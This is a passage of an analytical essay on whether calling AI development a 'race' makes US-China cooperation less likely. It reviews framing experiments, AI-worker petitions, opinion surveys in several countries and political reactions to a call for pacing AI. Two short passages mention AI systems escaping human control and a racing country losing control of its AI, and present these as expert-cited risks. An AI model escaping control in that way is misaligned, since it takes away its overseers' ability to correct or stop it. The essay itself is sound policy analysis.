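The name of a game can affect whether people cooperate. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in 2004 in which American students played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers called it the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others, but kept the rules and payoffs the same. In the first round, about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game.

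The researchers had chosen students whose acquaintances considered them especially likely to cooperate or to compete. These reputations didn't predict what the students did. The researchers also found that Israeli pilots' instructors failed to predict which pilots would cooperate. People who know a player well may therefore give too much weight to character and too little to how the player understands the situation.

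Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in Sweden in 2012 with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time, but not when one player saw the other's choice before moving. The game's name probably works mainly by changing what players expect of each other.

Many people are willing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the other player will, so for them it is more like a stag hunt. A friendlier name then helps only if it raises trust past the point where cooperating becomes worthwhile. In the two stag hunts described earlier, that point was a 1/9 chance of the other player cooperating in one and an 11/12 chance in the other, so raising the expected chance from a third to two thirds wouldn't change the best choice in either.

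### From students to AI developers

Student experiments can show that a group label or a name is enough to change behaviour, because researchers assign the labels and names at random. Like the AI race experiment, they can't show how much either would affect the head of an AI lab. Three students who met ten minutes ago have no history with their opponents, and an executive may be more loyal to a company than the students are to their team. Larger international samples show that favouritism isn't limited to Western students, but they don't show how strong it would be in someone who runs an AI lab.

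There is little direct evidence of whether AI researchers feel more loyal to their employer, their profession or their country. One of the clearest signs of a professional identity shared across companies is the July 2026 petition for tools to pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called it "striking" that staff from bitter rivals agreed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

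But signing didn't require much disloyalty. Amodei signed, OpenAI endorsed the petition, and nobody had to slow down. A slowdown that bound every company would also protect each one from its competitors, so an employee could have signed entirely out of loyalty to their employer. Almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, which may mean some were less sure their employer approved. The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

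An earlier petition is a better test because its signers publicly opposed contracts their own employers might make, which is riskier than signing something their chief executive supports. In February 2026, according to Lee (2026), current and former staff of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which objected to the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight.

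Seventy people added comments to the July petition. Because they chose to comment, they may not represent the other signatories, but they had different ideas about what hinders cooperation. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. That would be true in a stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

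The comments also differ on who belongs to the larger group. Google's Michael Thiessen wanted to work with China, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily but saw an arms race with China as a much greater threat. At least 98% of the first day's signers worked for four American companies, so the petition provides little evidence of how Chinese researchers see their American colleagues.

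## Which ways of talking about AI raise or lower support for cooperation?

Some researchers think that calling AI development a race helps to make it one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that race talk partly reflects real events, such as companies competing for a small number of talented researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI. But they think other descriptions could encourage collaboration. If they are right, describing AI development differently could make cooperation more likely, and would cost much less than inspecting data centres.

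### From words to policy

Race talk causes a race only if several things happen. Influential people must use it often. Officials or developers who hear it must become more afraid of losing, or less hopeful that a rival would cooperate, and then weaken rules, spend more or hurry as a result. The rival must then notice and respond in the same way, which makes the original claim of a race look correct.

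There is good evidence that people often talk about AI as a race or a war. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that two of the four dominant ways of describing AI were of this kind. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published by Transformer and based largely on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal.

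American companies took up the story of an AI race with China after China published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, says companies and security officials have used the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules.

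It is harder to show that the argument changed anyone's mind. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors were warning about China. But AI was also improving quickly, so the Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway. Talk of a race with China has also often failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to stay ahead of China. The ban never became law, and California enacted an AI law, SB 53, a few months later.

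People have also used the need to beat China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, wanted to get the world to run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips. If people can use "we must win" to justify both, the phrase may matter less than what they already believed or wanted.

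There is especially little evidence that American race talk influences China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This effect is plausible, but one conversation can't show how common it is. Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. If so, the Chinese government still had not announced a race to AGI after eight years of American race talk.

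Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks and also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's policy.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country could win an AI race by weakening its rules, leaving aside whether "race" is a fair description. This would work only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and getting ahead without rules makes the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that dropped its safeguards to gain a few months would soon lose its lead and still face the danger.

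The weakest part of this case is the claim that good rules often help innovation. Much of the research is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to a rule that makes a lab wait 60 days before using its newest model. Past gaps may also be a poor guide if recursive self-improvement lets a leader pull away. Abiri's argument is stronger as a case for keeping rules that cause little delay, such as requirements to protect model weights from theft, since these can help a country keep its lead.

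### The case for trying to win

People who want the United States to win think the danger exists whether or not they talk about it. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Alex Karp, the head of the defence contractor Palantir, says that either America will own AI or its adversaries will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, take their clearest statement of the case for it from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would depend on who got it.

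If China would compete just as hard whatever Americans called the competition, avoiding the word "race" would gain nothing and might leave the United States less prepared. A large lead could even make AI safer, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so on this view the United States should get ahead before it negotiates. Amodei made a related proposal in 2024, in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, limit their rivals' access to chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform.

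Some of these people profit from the story. Transformer reports that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Aschenbrenner's investment fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

Sarah Kreps makes a more unusual case for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead and governments may miscalculate, so getting through it faster could make war less likely. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that haste is already making developers cut corners, which could lead to accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument also depends on clear information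 making rivals more careful, but in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model it doesn't always have that effect.

The blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't prove that going fast is each one's best choice. In a stag hunt, they may all be going fast only because each expects the others to. Calling the situation a race suggests that the others are certain to continue, so there is no point in asking them to stop. It also makes harm to bystanders sound unavoidable.

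Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. People who expect China to speed up even if America slows down will probably see race talk as a useful warning, while those who think China is mainly reacting to America will see it as helping to cause the race.

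### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested several of these messages on the American public in June 2018. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults and weighted the answers to represent the country. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the research.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and other uses. About a quarter of the participants read nothing else. The others read one of three further messages, which the computer chose at random:

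- **Stay ahead of China.** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and work with American companies on military systems. A leaked memo by a senior national security official said China had assembled the basic components it needed to win.
- **Danger.** The two countries might rush to use military AI that they didn't fully understand or couldn't control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Musk warned that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three".
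- **Common humanity.** This began with the same paragraph about danger but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but said researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Participants then gave their opinion of two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, in ways such as joint research or common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

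| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further message | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Danger | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The remaining participants were neutral or didn't know.

None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. The only clear effect was that the danger message reduced agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% decrease in agreement, which makes it sound larger than it was. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. On a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.6 to 0.4.

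The message about staying ahead of China did not increase support for military investment. But even the people who received no further message had already read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only the effect of hearing more about one. It can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race.

The experiment also doesn't show that appeals to common humanity fail. The danger and common humanity messages shared a paragraph and differed only in the final quotation, so any difference in their effects came from that quotation or from chance. Musk blamed competition between countries and predicted a world war. Hawking spoke about the dangers of AI in general, didn't mention competition, and ended hopefully. Participants may also have trusted one man more than the other. To find out whether common humanity matters, researchers would need to have the same person deliver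 both messages and recruit more participants. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of up to about six percentage points in the share who agree could easily be due to chance.

Many participants saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment, which looks low for such a weak correlation. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among those who read the danger message. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that campaigners should explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely, since many people don't assume this.

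On average, people in the survey also saw a 48% chance that the United States and China would cooperate to make AI safe and consistent with human values, and a 40% chance that they would cooperate to prevent surveillance that violates privacy. These expectations would matter if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating only if the other cooperates too.

Americans in 2018 may also have overestimated how advanced China was in AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked half the participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. In the first group, 46% rated American research as above average or the best in the world, while 53% of the second group gave Chinese research those ratings. The researchers cite an estimate from that time that China had only about half of America's AI capability, and warn that exaggerating China's capability could increase tension.

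### Opinion in seven countries

The 2018 survey covered only Americans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person repeatedly chose between two imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices without asking them directly.

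Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international plans to national ones, but by only about a quarter as much. The averages hide some large differences:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or companies? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
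| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

China and the United States, whose agreement matters most, are the only two of the seven countries whose people don't prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have less to gain from such rules, and point to similar patterns in trade and environmental policy. This explanation is reasonable, but seven countries are too few to test it. China and the United States also differ from most of the others in ways unrelated to AI, such as size and military power.

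People can prefer national rules without opposing cooperation. When people rated each plan separately, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. The plans left out which countries would take part and what anyone would have to give up, so a British participant who chose an international plan may have imagined working with France rather than China. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others.

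Chinese participants, like British and American ones, were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). People in China may be reluctant to criticise their government's policies in a survey, though choosing between imaginary plans probably feels less risky than answering a direct question. The results suggest that many Chinese people would trust their own government to write the rules for AI, not that the public is demanding an unregulated race.

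Experts in the United States and China seem to have more in common than the two countries' publics do. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading technical and policy figures. People in both countries worried about AGI, about AI rapidly improving itself, and about systems escaping human control. The statements don't show how common these worries are among experts who haven't spoken publicly, and people who worry about a danger may not trust a rival to help prevent it.

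### Beating China or staying safe?

American polls can seem to contradict one another because their questions cover different things. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that the research organisation ran that spring, funded by its own income and donations. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 for "unimportant" to 10 for "critical to U.S. national interest". The most common answer was 10, which 37% chose, and 72% chose 6 or higher. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

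RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top priority. But the survey question didn't mention any tradeoffs, and most people would like their country to lead in something important if it didn't mean giving anything up. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this to mean that the worry is mostly about China in general, not about AI. If so, talking less about an AI race might not reduce that worry much.

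When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, people usually choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, which names no outside sponsor. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might mean giving up the American lead to China. Support was stronger among Democrats, but more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. In the company's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters would like both safety and the lead, as they did in 2018.

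*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels. The institute asked about government oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for testing the most capable models for national security and highest for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The questions described different policies as well as using different wording, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

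Voters' answers to two questions about data centres show more clearly how much the alternative matters. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the data centre came with safety rules and protection for workers, although the ban was described in the same way. People who seem to oppose AI may therefore be objecting to the particular terms offered, and the same could be true of people who seem to oppose an agreement with China.

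None of these 2025 and 2026 polls included a question about an actual deal with China. The closest, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, was about coordinating on standards with America's allies, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to keep AI from the country's adversaries. A better poll would describe a specific agreement, such as one in which both countries delay new models by 60 days and admit inspectors, and test whether people would still support it if the inspectors might miss some cheating. It should also vary who proposes the agreement, since people may like an idea more when it comes from their own party.

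### Voters and decision-makers

Voters influence treaties and decisions about training models only indirectly, when politicians fear losing elections or companies fear losing customers. Governments often don't do what voters want. Lundgren and Tallberg find that American policy, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, poorly matches what Americans say they want. Persuading millions of people might therefore not change policy, though persuading a dozen of the people who set it could.

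Lundgren and Tallberg separately examined participants with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs. They cared somewhat less about putting safety ahead of innovation, but their views on international rules did not differ significantly from those of other participants. This group resembled decision-makers more than the average participant did, but their jobs are still very different from working in the White House or running an AI lab.

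*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares local policymakers' answers to the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly in the second year, and by then a majority of Republican officials supported it too. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the officials may have been responding to what AI could do rather than to how people described it. The survey didn't vary the wording of its questions, so it can't separate the two.

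No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether national officials or AI researchers hear AI development described as a race. Researchers could adapt the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which members of the public answered questions, read a randomly chosen set of articles and then answered again. Some articles described AI as if it were human, some avoided this, and others emphasised severe risks to society. A similar experiment could give congressional staff or lab employees the same facts about China, framed as a race, as a shared danger or in neutral language. The neutral version would supply the comparison that Zhang and Dafoe's experiment lacked.

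The effect on officials could be larger or smaller than on the public. Officials know more and have firmer opinions, so a few paragraphs may not change their minds. But the name alone had a large effect in the Wall Street Game, and an official who hears every day that China will never slow down may stop looking for evidence that it might.

### Replies to the call for pacing

The political response to Amodei's September 12 essay shows how decision-makers use these arguments, but not whether the arguments persuade them. Two days later, the New York Times reported that Trump thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite that article for his claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead.

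If winning really does decide everything, that is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason not to slow down together, because two countries that slow down equally can keep the same gap between them. To reject a joint slowdown too, Trump would have to argue that China would cheat and that inspectors wouldn't catch it in time. "Whoever wins, wins" sounds final because it leaves out this question. Cheating is a serious worry, but people can investigate whether inspectors would catch it in time.

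Trump's belief in a race also didn't stop him from agreeing to the AI dialogue with Xi later that month. Bessent, his Treasury secretary, had earlier written on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Like many voters, both men want to win but also support some cooperation.

Chinese state media suspect that Amodei's warnings were meant to help the United States, and his plan gives Chinese officials some reason to share that suspicion. Under the plan, democratic countries would agree on limits before approaching China, and Amodei has long supported restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese official could easily see this as a Cold War strategy in which the United States slows down only as much as it can without losing its lead, and asks China to accept second place for the sake of humanity.

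Talking about a shared danger probably won't remove that suspicion, because the plan's terms cause it, not the word "race". An exchange of knowledge like the one Stafford and Trager propose might do more to reduce it, as might letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres on the same terms as American inspectors in China. American officials who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything would find either offer hard to make.
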